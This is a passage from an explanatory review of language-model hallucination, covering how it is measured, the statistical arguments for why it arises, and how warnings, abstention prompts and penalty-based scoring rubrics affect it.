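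| Measure | Average | BBC summaries from Maynez and colleagues | Dialogue (DialFact) | Dialogue (BEGIN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 81.5 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 82.6 |
| SummaC (entailment by sentence) | 81.4 | 71.3 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| Q² (questions and answers) | 80.7 | 68.7 | 86.1 | 79.7 |
| BERTScore | 71.4 | 62.8 | 64.2 | 87.9 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 63.8 | 46.2 | 72.3 | 86.4 |
| Entailment, SummaC and Q² combined | 86.0 | 76.6 | 90.4 | 86.2 |

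The entailment and question-based methods at the top of the table worked reasonably well across tasks, but none was best everywhere. Word overlap did slightly worse than guessing on the BBC summaries, yet it beat all three of them on BEGIN. Honovich and colleagues explain that supported replies in BEGIN share many more words with the source than unsupported replies do. A researcher who tested word overlap only on BEGIN could easily have mistaken it for a good measure of hallucination.

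Averaging the three leading methods gave better results on most datasets, because they often made different mistakes. But all three did worse when the source was longer than about 200 words, and could miss subtle errors. For example, in one news story, police interviewed the French politician François Fillon and his wife over claims that she had been paid for fake work. A summary said the claims were about her working illegally. Q² gave the summary a high score because most of its questions had the same answer in both texts. In dialogue, some methods rejected harmless personal remarks such as "I've never heard of stamps".

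Some of the methods' apparent mistakes were errors in the human labels. Honovich and colleagues examined 80 texts that all three leading methods had misjudged and found that 35 had the wrong label, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100 texts. The methods were therefore somewhat more accurate than their scores suggest.

### When the reference is only a short answer

Honovich and colleagues compared generated text with source material at least one sentence long. Tests of open questions often supply only a short reference answer, and Valjakka and colleagues show that a measure can perform badly when it treats that answer as a complete source.

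The study used 300 questions, split roughly equally among TriviaQA (simple factual questions), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and TruthfulQA (questions about popular misconceptions). Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question, producing 900 answers. One person labelled all the answers as hallucinated or not, and a second person labelled 300 of them. The two agreed on 271 of the 300, or 90.3% (kappa = 0.81). Agreement was lowest on TruthfulQA (kappa = 0.69).

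The study distinguishes two ways of labelling an answer *a* when the dataset supplies a set of reference answers *R*. A label of 1 means the answer is hallucinated.

- faithfulness to the reference: *y*_faith(*a*, *R*) = 1 if *R* ⊭ *c* for at least one claim *c* in *a*
- factual correctness: *y*_fact(*a*, *R*) = 1 if, for at least one claim *c* in *a*, either *R* ⊨ ¬*c* or *c* is specific, verifiable and false

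The faithfulness rule rejects an answer if it makes any claim that the reference doesn't support. The correctness rule rejects it only if a claim contradicts the reference or gets a specific detail wrong, such as a name, date or number. The rules give different results when a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference lacks.

| Answer to the Yarra question | Faithfulness rule | Correctness rule |
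|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 0 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | 1 | 1 |
| Sydney | 1 | 1 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | 1 | 0 |

The annotators followed the correctness rule. They started with the reference, and if it didn't settle a question, they could consult Wikipedia or search the web. By this standard, 401 of the 900 answers (45%) were hallucinated.

Valjakka and colleagues then compared the human labels with those from automatic measures, including seven LLM judges. One prompt for the judges contained the faithfulness rule and an instruction not to use outside knowledge. Another contained the correctness rule and a note that a detail missing from the reference did not count as a contradiction. The table shows the published error counts, summed across the three models that wrote the answers.

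| Measure | Correct answers it flagged (of 499) | Hallucinated answers it missed (of 401) | Hallucination rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict entailment | 468 | 6 | 96% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 381 | 4 | 86% |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 76 | 47 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 84 | 43 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 54 | 58 | 44% |
| BERTScore | 146 | 123 | 47% |
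| ROUGE-L | 63 | 195 | 30% |

For the same answers, the reported hallucination rate ranged from 30% to 96%. Strict entailment flagged 94% of the correct answers, and these false positives made up nearly all its errors. The entailment model was similar to the one that did so well in *TRUE*, but was trained on different data. It probably did worse here mainly because a one-word reference entails very little.

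A measure can give a plausible rate even when many of its labels are wrong. BERTScore's rate of 47% was close to the human figure of 45%, but it mislabelled 269 of the 900 answers. The rates were close because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both leading models, but with the faithfulness prompt GPT-5.4 flagged more than four times as many correct answers as Claude did. Valjakka and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps GPT-5.4 followed the prompt literally, while Claude accepted true additions that it was instructed to reject. If so, GPT-5.4's low agreement with the annotators reflects the instruction more than its ability to judge. With the correctness prompt, the two models' results were much closer.

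The correctness prompt was also longer and set out a sequence of decisions, so its format might have helped. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini short and structured versions of both rules. Switching from the faithfulness rule to the correctness rule raised the kappa with human labels from 0.41 to 0.71 in the short format and from 0.31 to 0.74 in the structured one. Adding structure made little difference to agreement under the correctness rule and reduced it under the faithfulness rule.

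A clear rule did not make every judge accurate. All seven judges passed six simple checks on the correctness prompt, one of which included a true addition. But when Llama-3-8B applied the same prompt to the real answers, it missed 260 of the 401 hallucinated ones.

### Removing the extra details

If true additions caused the false alarms, removing them should make a judge more accurate. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on the 140 answers that both annotators had considered free of hallucination. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted everything except the core answer, without adding or rewriting any words. Human reviewers rejected two of the shortened answers, which left 138 pairs. The average length fell from 48 words to 16.

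GPT-5-mini judged both versions of each answer with the faithfulness prompt. It flagged 73 of the original answers (53%) as hallucinated, but only 32 of the shortened ones (23%). The verdict changed from hallucinated to correct for 45 answers and from correct to hallucinated for four. This is strong evidence that elaboration caused many of the false alarms, but not all of them, because GPT-5-mini flagged 28 answers in both versions.

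These results affect research on detection methods as well as published hallucination rates. Researchers testing a detector need to know which answers are wrong, and they often decide this by comparing answers with short references. A detector that correctly accepts the Yarra answer would then be marked wrong. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether each sentence-length answer in their tests meant the same as the expected one, but they labelled the claims in longer biographies by hand.

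The study covers only English questions with short references, and relatively small models wrote the answers. The main comparisons use one annotator's labels, and the researchers didn't record how often the annotators looked outside the reference. They also collected no human labels under the faithfulness rule, so the "errors" in the table are errors only if the goal is factual correctness. For a summary, the faithfulness rule may be the right one.

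A length limit also cut off 258 of the answers, 192 of them to TruthfulQA questions. GPT-5.4's kappa with the correctness prompt was 0.79 on complete answers and 0.56 on cut-off ones. Agreement seems to fall with length even when answers are complete. The three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4–5% of the shortest answers and 18–19% of the longest complete ones. Agreement on essays or reports could be lower still.

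### What a single rate hides

The choice of unit, which changed the rates for medical summaries, can also change a comparison between languages. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, trained a classifier to mark each token of an answer as supported or unsupported by a passage. In answers by a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, it marked 36% of tokens as unsupported in Icelandic, about twice the 17% in Danish. The share of answers with at least one unsupported token was only slightly higher in Icelandic, at 60% compared with 52% in Danish. Thoresen and Smart warn that false positives may inflate the rates, particularly in languages with less training text.

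Most rates also don't reflect how serious each error is. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, lists equal weighting of facts as one of the method's basic assumptions. A wrong date in a minor anecdote therefore lowers a biography's score as much as a wrong profession.

In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) measured the frequency and severity of hallucinations separately. They asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, the branch of dentistry concerned with straightening teeth. They planted something fictitious, such as an invented bracket system, in 45 of the questions. They then sorted the errors by what might happen if a clinician relied on them.

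| Content of the response | Share of 500 responses |
|---|---|
| Any hallucination | 89.8% |
| A citation they could not verify, or a finding credited to the wrong source | 84.0% |
| A device that does not exist | 19.6% |
| An error that could change a treatment decision | 13.0% |

A response could count in more than one row. Unverifiable citations largely determined the overall rate. Llama 3.3 gave an average of 10.8 citations per response, and nearly half of them were not in PubMed or CrossRef, two large databases of research papers. Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average of 3.0, and about 16% of them were not in either database.

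The choice of measure also affected the comparison between models. Their overall rates ranged from 73% to 100%, but their rates of potentially treatment-changing errors ranged only from 10% to 16%. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Allaf and Ozcan found no statistically significant difference between any two models on these errors. They say that the two measures rank the models differently, but only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 swap places. The gaps between models change more than the order does. The study was too small to detect modest differences reliably, so it doesn't show that the models are equally safe.

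Part of the overall rate came from the checking process. In 78 responses, the only fault recorded was a citation left unchecked because the database request failed. Without these responses, the rate falls from 89.8% to 74.2%. The researchers also reviewed 53 responses that a program had flagged for unsourced numbers and found a wrong number in only nine.

The 13% figure also calls for caution, because Allaf and Ozcan decided which types of error were serious and no outside clinician rated the responses. Under their rules, an invented treatment protocol could count only when the question contained a planted falsehood, and 60 of the 65 most serious responses were to such questions. So neither 90% nor 13% estimates how often these models go wrong in ordinary use.

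They also classed an invented device as wasting a clinician's time rather than endangering the patient. Counting invented devices as serious raises the share from 13.0% to 24.8%. Across the six definitions they tried, the share ranged from 11.4% to 43.6%, so serious errors were always much rarer than hallucinations in general.

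## Why do language models produce unsupported and false text?

A system that works from a source can produce unsupported or false text because of its training examples, the way it processes the source, facts it learnt earlier or the words it has already generated, all of which Ji and colleagues discuss. A chatbot answering from memory doesn't use a source, but there is a statistical argument that pretraining would lead it to produce errors even if all its training text were true.

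### Training text that goes beyond the source

Training on pairs of sources and reference texts raises the probability that a model assigns to each reference text, including the parts its source does not support. Suppose 100 fact boxes in a dataset omit the person's nationality, but 60 of the matching biographies state it. A model that fits these data well will state a nationality for about 60% of such boxes. The biographers knew the nationality, but the model has to guess it from clues such as the person's name.

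Source-reference divergence is part of the task in open conversation, but elsewhere it can be an accident of how researchers collect data. For example, Dhingra and colleagues (cited by Ji and colleagues) found that 62% of the opening sentences in WikiBio contain information missing from the fact box.

The best evidence that divergence causes hallucination comes from experiments that change the training text. In the FaithDial experiment, models became more faithful after training on replies that crowd workers had corrected. The workers also expanded vague replies, so removing unsupported content may not explain the whole improvement.

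Divergence isn't the only cause. Parikh and colleagues, cited by Ji and colleagues, still found hallucination when a dataset had very little divergence.

### Misreading the source

In the older systems that Ji and colleagues describe, an encoder turns the source into numbers and a decoder writes the output from them. The encoder can learn false correlations between parts of the training data. The decoder can draw on the wrong part of the source and mix up two similar people, which may be how a system produces the name "Roger Nadal".

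The evidence for misreading is mostly indirect. Maynez and colleagues found that systems contradicted BBC articles far more often than the journalists did, which suggests misreading, but a system could also encode an article correctly and then produce a more familiar phrase that contradicts it. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to change how well a system reads without changing how it writes.

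The way a model chooses each word can also raise the risk of hallucination. Dziri and others found that top-*k* sampling, which draws each token at random from the *k* most probable ones, was associated with more hallucination. Ji and colleagues, who cite this work, suspect that the added randomness is responsible.

### Facts learnt in training

A model can also replace what the source states with its parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights. In the clearest test of this, Longpre and colleagues swapped the name that answered a question in a passage for another name, and models often ignored the altered passage. A model that still gave the original name was presumably relying on its weights, because the passage no longer gave that name as the answer. In more recent tests by Jeripity Venkata, the leading models nearly always followed a false sentence they were given, so this cause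 is weaker in some models and settings than in others.

### Building on earlier words

During training, a model predicts each token of a human-written text from the correct tokens before it, but when it generates text, it predicts from tokens it has produced itself. Researchers call this gap exposure bias. If a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Paris, for example, it may go on to describe a Parisian childhood, because few of its training texts continue from that mistake and so it has had little training in recovering from it.

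Kalai and Vempala argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that predicting one token at a time is not in itself a statistical cause of hallucination. A model that predicted the probability of every next token perfectly would also produce whole documents with the right frequencies. Exposure bias can therefore only amplify the errors of an imperfect model.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested whether a claim is more likely to be unsupported when it follows another unsupported claim, using long answers that open models wrote without a source document. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 29% of the time for one with 8 billion. After an unsupported claim, these rates were about 80% and 50%, or 1.08 and 1.71 times as high.

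A difficult topic could produce the same pattern, because a model that has learnt little about a subject tends to make several false claims in a row. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the increase remained. This only partly controls for difficulty, since one part of an answer can still be about something more obscure than the rest.

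Chakrabarti also tried to break the chain. A stronger and a weaker model each calculated probabilities for the next token. Where they differed sharply, a program adjusted the weaker model's probabilities to reduce the most extreme disagreements while keeping the average disagreement the same. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%. Some of this gain may come from the stronger model's better knowledge, because its probabilities guided every adjustment.

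On one set of questions, the smallest Qwen3 model's rate of unsupported claims rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 11% to about 28%. The larger model deteriorated faster, but it was still far more accurate at the end of an answer than the smaller one was at the start. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is therefore stronger than these figures support.

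These results show that errors cluster and spread. They are only indirect evidence for exposure bias, because Chakrabarti did not compare models trained on human text with models trained to continue their own output.

### Recognising valid text and producing it

All these causes involve some flaw in the data or the model's use of it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining would produce errors even with flawless data. They start with an easier task than writing, which is judging whether a given text is valid. They reason that if a model's probabilities can't separate valid texts from errors, the model can't reliably produce only valid ones.

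Their argument uses these quantities:

- *V* and *E*: the sets of valid texts and errors, which together make up all the plausible texts; |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of texts in each
- *p*: the distribution of the training text, which contains no errors
- *p̂*: the model's distribution, so *p̂*(*x*) is the probability that it produces the text *x*
- err: the generation error, which is the total probability that *p̂* gives to texts in *E*

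The "Is it valid?" test consists half of valid texts drawn from *p* and half of errors chosen uniformly at random from *E*. The model becomes a classifier through a simple rule, which accepts a text as valid if *p̂*(*x*) is greater than 1/|*E*| and rejects it otherwise. The classification error, err_iiv, is the share of the test that this rule gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

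The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ is |*p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)|, where *A* is the set of texts that the rule accepts. It is the gap between how often the model produces such texts and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The proof considers two mistakes the classifier can make, one of which is to accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the classifier accepts only text that the model produces with a probability above 1/|*E*|. The errors it accepts are therefore at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test.

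The classifier can also reject valid texts. Suppose these make up a share *q* of the training distribution. They then make up *q*/2 of the test, because only half of the test consists of valid texts. By the definition of δ, the model must give all rejected texts, valid or not, a total probability of at least *q* − δ. At most |*V*|/|*E*| of this can go to valid texts, since there are no more than |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. Errors therefore get at least *q* − δ − |*V*|/|*E*|. Adding the results for both kinds of mistake gives the bound.

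Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of someone who does not appear in its training data, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It classifies the errors correctly and the valid date incorrectly, which gives err_iiv = 1/2. It accepts nothing, so δ = 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's true error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

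δ measures one form of miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues expect to be small after pretraining. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to real text. If the model produced the accepted texts too often or too rarely overall, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty, so training tends to close the gap. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

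### The birthday bound

Kalai and colleagues apply this result to arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which a model can't work out from other facts. Sums are different, because someone who knows the rules of arithmetic can add two numbers they have never seen together.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many such facts are missing from the training data by counting those that appear exactly once. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. When 20% of the birthday statements in a large sample concern people whose birthday appears once, the chance that the next statement concerns someone new is also about 20%. The model can only guess these people's birthdays, and a guess among 365 dates is nearly always wrong. The pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

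The full bound has some small corrections. Let sr be the share of the *N* training examples that state a fact appearing only once, and let |*E*| now be the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The bound is about 19% for sr = 20%, a billion training examples and δ = 0. With a million examples it falls to about 8%, so the 20% figure assumes a very large dataset. That figure also assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. If users ask more often about obscure people, the error rate could be higher.

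Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the lower bound. It memorises every answer in its training data and guesses evenly among the possible answers to other questions. Missing facts alone therefore need not raise the error rate much above the share of facts that appear only once in the training data.

Small experiments support the relationship. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that when Miao and Kearns varied the amount of novelty in the training data in simulations, hallucination changed as predicted. *Innovation* (2026) tested *n*-gram models, which predict each word from a few preceding ones. The share of generated statements absent from the training data closely tracked the hallucination rate under each of five judges.

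The bound does not imply that models will make errors about facts that appear many times, such as national capitals, and models rarely get those wrong. But models have often invented books and articles, even though real titles usually appear in several places, such as catalogues and authors' own web pages. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store all these titles.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model with limited memory must treat some non-facts as confidently as facts, and finds this pattern in very small transformers, including one with 15,145 parameters. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for random facts. If true statements are rare among the possible ones and the model can store only limited information about each, it can't recall a substantial share of the facts without also accepting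 some falsehoods.

### Why models keep guessing

After pretraining, developers could teach models to abstain when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists partly because of the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model has an answer that is 30% likely to be right. Its expected score for giving that answer is:

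0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

Benchmarks usually give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, which rewards guessing. If a model has a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, guessing will earn about 30 points and produce about 70 false answers, while abstaining will earn no points and produce no errors. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. If a wrong answer lost one point, the 30% guess would have an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and abstaining would be better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares the usual scoring to a multiple-choice exam in which a wild guess might be lucky but a blank is sure to earn nothing.

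Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower (3 or 4) than a fair answer with factual errors (5 or 6).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two models on SimpleQA, the test of rare facts described earlier. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

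They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This lowered the accuracy of all four models tested (Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. But when one point was deducted for each wrong answer, all four models' scores rose, and Gemini's went from 0.43 to 0.52.

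The arithmetic is sound, but it is harder to tell how much hallucination these tests cause. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not cause hallucination directly. They influence a model through developers' choices about what to train, keep and release. Kalai and colleagues did not test how a model would turn out if its developers had used different scores throughout. Some developers have made models more cautious despite the incentive, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon.

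### What the theorem leaves open

The bound does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors of this kind, which is consistent with the bound because the model is badly calibrated. It always gives a reply that may be rare in the training text, so δ can be close to 1, in which case the right-hand side of the inequality is zero or below. Kalai and colleagues also describe a more useful system, which answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and abstains on everything else. They conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further.

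Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli reach a stronger conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), but they define hallucination more broadly, as any difference between a model's output and the correct one. Replying "I don't know" to a question that has an answer therefore counts as hallucination. They use the theory of computation to show that any computable model, however it is built, will fail on some problem whose correct answers are computable. They show that such failures exist but do not predict how common they are in ordinary use.

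Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) study a trade-off between validity and breadth. As Kalai and colleagues summarise it, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model that only repeats one true sentence makes no errors but has no breadth. In this work, avoiding errors means losing breadth, whereas in the theorem of Kalai and colleagues it means losing calibration.

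### When the answer is in plain view

The birthday argument depends on missing information, so it does not explain why a model contradicts a document in its prompt. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that such errors must occur, because anyone who can check an output against its source can filter out the contradictions.

The later theorem does cover prompts, including ones that contain a document. But if a model's probabilities separate faithful summaries from unfaithful ones well, err_iiv is close to zero and the bound gives no minimum error rate. If the probabilities separate the summaries poorly, the theorem predicts errors but doesn't explain why the separation is poor when all the evidence is available.

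Kalai and colleagues attribute some of these failures to poor models. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found the single D. Chunking explains this failure well but is unlikely to explain why a summary gives the wrong year.

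The grading incentive does not explain much here either. It explains why a model guesses when it lacks an answer, but a model that is given the document does not need to guess.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models make errors even when they have the necessary information. They wrote 2,925 descriptions, each of which fitted two similar scientists until an added fact ruled one out. One describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and the model has to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. One version of the prompt gave only the two names, so the model had to recall the relevant facts. Another also included a profile of each scientist. Separate questions tested whether the model could recall the deciding fact about each candidate.

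| Model and amount of reasoning | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles | Share of names-only errors where the model recalled both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, none | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2% | 0% | 80% |
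| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |

The last column suggests that missing knowledge is not the only cause of the errors. In 36% to 80% of them, the model could state both facts that decided the answer when asked about each one separately. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rates may be misleading, but the same pattern appeared in every model.

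These errors don't look like ordinary guesses either. Guessing usually produces different answers on repeated attempts, but a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was often confident when it was wrong. Hu and colleagues tested it with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. The measure scored 0.53 at separating wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance.

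Supplying the profiles removed nearly all the errors, which is good evidence that these models can read a short text accurately when it contains the deciding fact. They did worse on 500 questions about everyday choices, where the prompt gave all the necessary information but following a familiar habit led to the wrong answer. In one question, the model has to decide whether the user should drive a mower to a bay or walk there without it, when maintenance staff are waiting there to read the mower's serial plate and try a key in its fuel cap. Gemini chose wrongly on 3.6% of these questions, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek on 36.4%. Hu and colleagues designed the questions to contain tempting wrong answers, so these rates will not apply to ordinary requests.

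Their explanation is that associations common in the training text can outweigh what the prompt states. If π(tempting) and π(correct) measure how common the two associations are, they derive that, roughly:

P(tempting answer) / P(correct answer) ≥ π(tempting) / π(correct)

This result depends heavily on Hu and colleagues' assumption that, once the prompt has brought both associations into play, nothing else in it makes one more likely than the other. A model that used the evidence in the prompt would violate that assumption, because details such as the serial plate should make driving the mower more likely. The inequality therefore describes what happens when a model does not use the evidence, but does not explain why it doesn't.

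The scientist results also do not fit a simple preference for whatever is more common, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on more specific associations, such as a link between a person and a prize or institution. They could not inspect the training data to measure how common these links were, so frequency is a plausible cause, but there is no direct evidence for it.

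The everyday questions seem to conflict with Jeripity Venkata's finding that models nearly always repeat a false sentence from the prompt. The difference may be that the everyday questions require more inference. The false sentence stated the answer outright, so the model only had to copy it. In the mower question, the model has to infer that the staff need the mower itself, despite a familiar association between short trips and walking. Summarising a long document also requires inferences, such as who "he" is or which of two events came first, and at those points the model could follow a familiar pattern instead of the document.

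## Why does instructing a model not to hallucinate fall short?

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and added, "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." On three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. The three different dates suggest the model was guessing, although the instruction was to answer only if it knew the date.

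The wording may be partly to blame, because the prompt didn't tell the model what to do if it didn't know the answer. A user could add "otherwise, say that you don't know". But neither better wording nor instruction tuning, which developers use to make models do what people ask, has been enough to stop models from inventing things, and the reasons only partly overlap.

### Warnings and requests for accuracy

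Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested a warning prompt on 300 simulated patient cases. Each case contained one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Six models responded to the cases under three conditions: with their usual settings, with the warning prompt, which was designed to reduce hallucination, and with the temperature set to 0. A response counted as a hallucination if it elaborated on the fabricated detail, for example by interpreting the result of a made-up test.

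The warning prompt lowered the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, going from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference. That setting makes a model choose its most probable words, which doesn't help if the most probable response accepts the false detail.

These figures don't show whether the warning made models worse at interpreting real laboratory tests. Every case contained a fabricated detail, so a prompt that made a model flag all tests as dubious would have scored just as well. A doctor needs a model that flags the invented test and still interprets the real ones. Mount Sinai's announcement of the study, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, recommends building tools that can detect dubious input and keeping people in charge of the decisions.

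A request for accuracy can even backfire. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that the summaries had broadened. A summary can broaden a conclusion by no longer limiting it to the people studied, by changing the past tense to the present, or by turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, one abstract reported that a procedure for patients at risk of losing a limb "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek's summary described it as "a safe and effective treatment option". That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the abstract, so it is an extrinsic hallucination under the strict entailment test.

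Peters and Chin-Yee tried three prompts. The first simply asked for a summary, the second told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies". The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts led to a summary with a broad conclusion that the abstract didn't contain.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Request for accuracy |
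|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

Across the whole study, the request for accuracy multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.9. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.11 to 3.26, so the true effect could be small. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may have something like the trouble people have when told not to think about a pink elephant, but they haven't tested this.

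A simpler explanation for why the request didn't help is that "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't specify what counts as an inaccuracy, so the model may not treat a change of tense as one. This doesn't explain why the request did harm. A more specific instruction might work better. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers automatically add a request for the past tense to users' prompts, but they didn't test this.

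A prompt can also describe when a model should decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets containing questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. In one example, a user says that a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog and asks how much to give her, without mentioning the dog's weight. Other questions contain a false assumption, or concern something nobody knows or events after the model's training.

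Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, a developer's standing instruction placed before the conversation, that listed situations in which a model should abstain. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained on more of the questions that called for it. The prompt didn't significantly lower precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, so the models hadn't simply become evasive.

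Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful but unlikely to fix what they call a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty. Their own result counts somewhat against that diagnosis, because a model that couldn't recognise unanswerable questions at all would not abstain on the right ones when prompted. In at least some of the original failures, the models must have been able to abstain but didn't do so by default.

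An instruction should be easier to follow when the prompt contains a text to check the answer against. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the clearest example, because asking it for accuracy cut its broad conclusions from 14 to 8. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments with false sentences, telling models to use their own knowledge also had the largest effect. But a source only makes it possible to follow such an instruction and doesn't guarantee that a model will, since the request didn't help the other three models in the table even though they were also given the abstract.

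### Stating the penalty for a wrong answer

The instruction "be accurate" doesn't specify how sure a model has to be. Someone playing a quiz may want a guess that is 30% likely to be right, while someone checking a lift's capacity probably doesn't. In their *Nature* paper of April 2026, Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, instructions that state how a question will be scored.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

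*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). The tester can make a chosen confidence *t* the break-even point by setting the penalty at *L* = *t* / (1 − *t*). Answering then improves the expected score only if the model is more than *t* sure. The last column shows what happens to an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Expected score at 80% confidence |
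|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

The same answer is worth giving under the first three rules but not under the last. An equivalent rubric gives *t* points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer, so answering has an expected score of *p* and abstaining has a certain score of *t*. Kalai and colleagues mostly used this version because they considered it easier to understand.

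In February 2026 they tested four leading models of the time on the 4,326 rare-fact questions in SimpleQA. They repeated the test with the consistency check described earlier, which makes a model abstain if its two answers disagree. The table shows average scores when a wrong answer loses one point.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Not stated, with check | Stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
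| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
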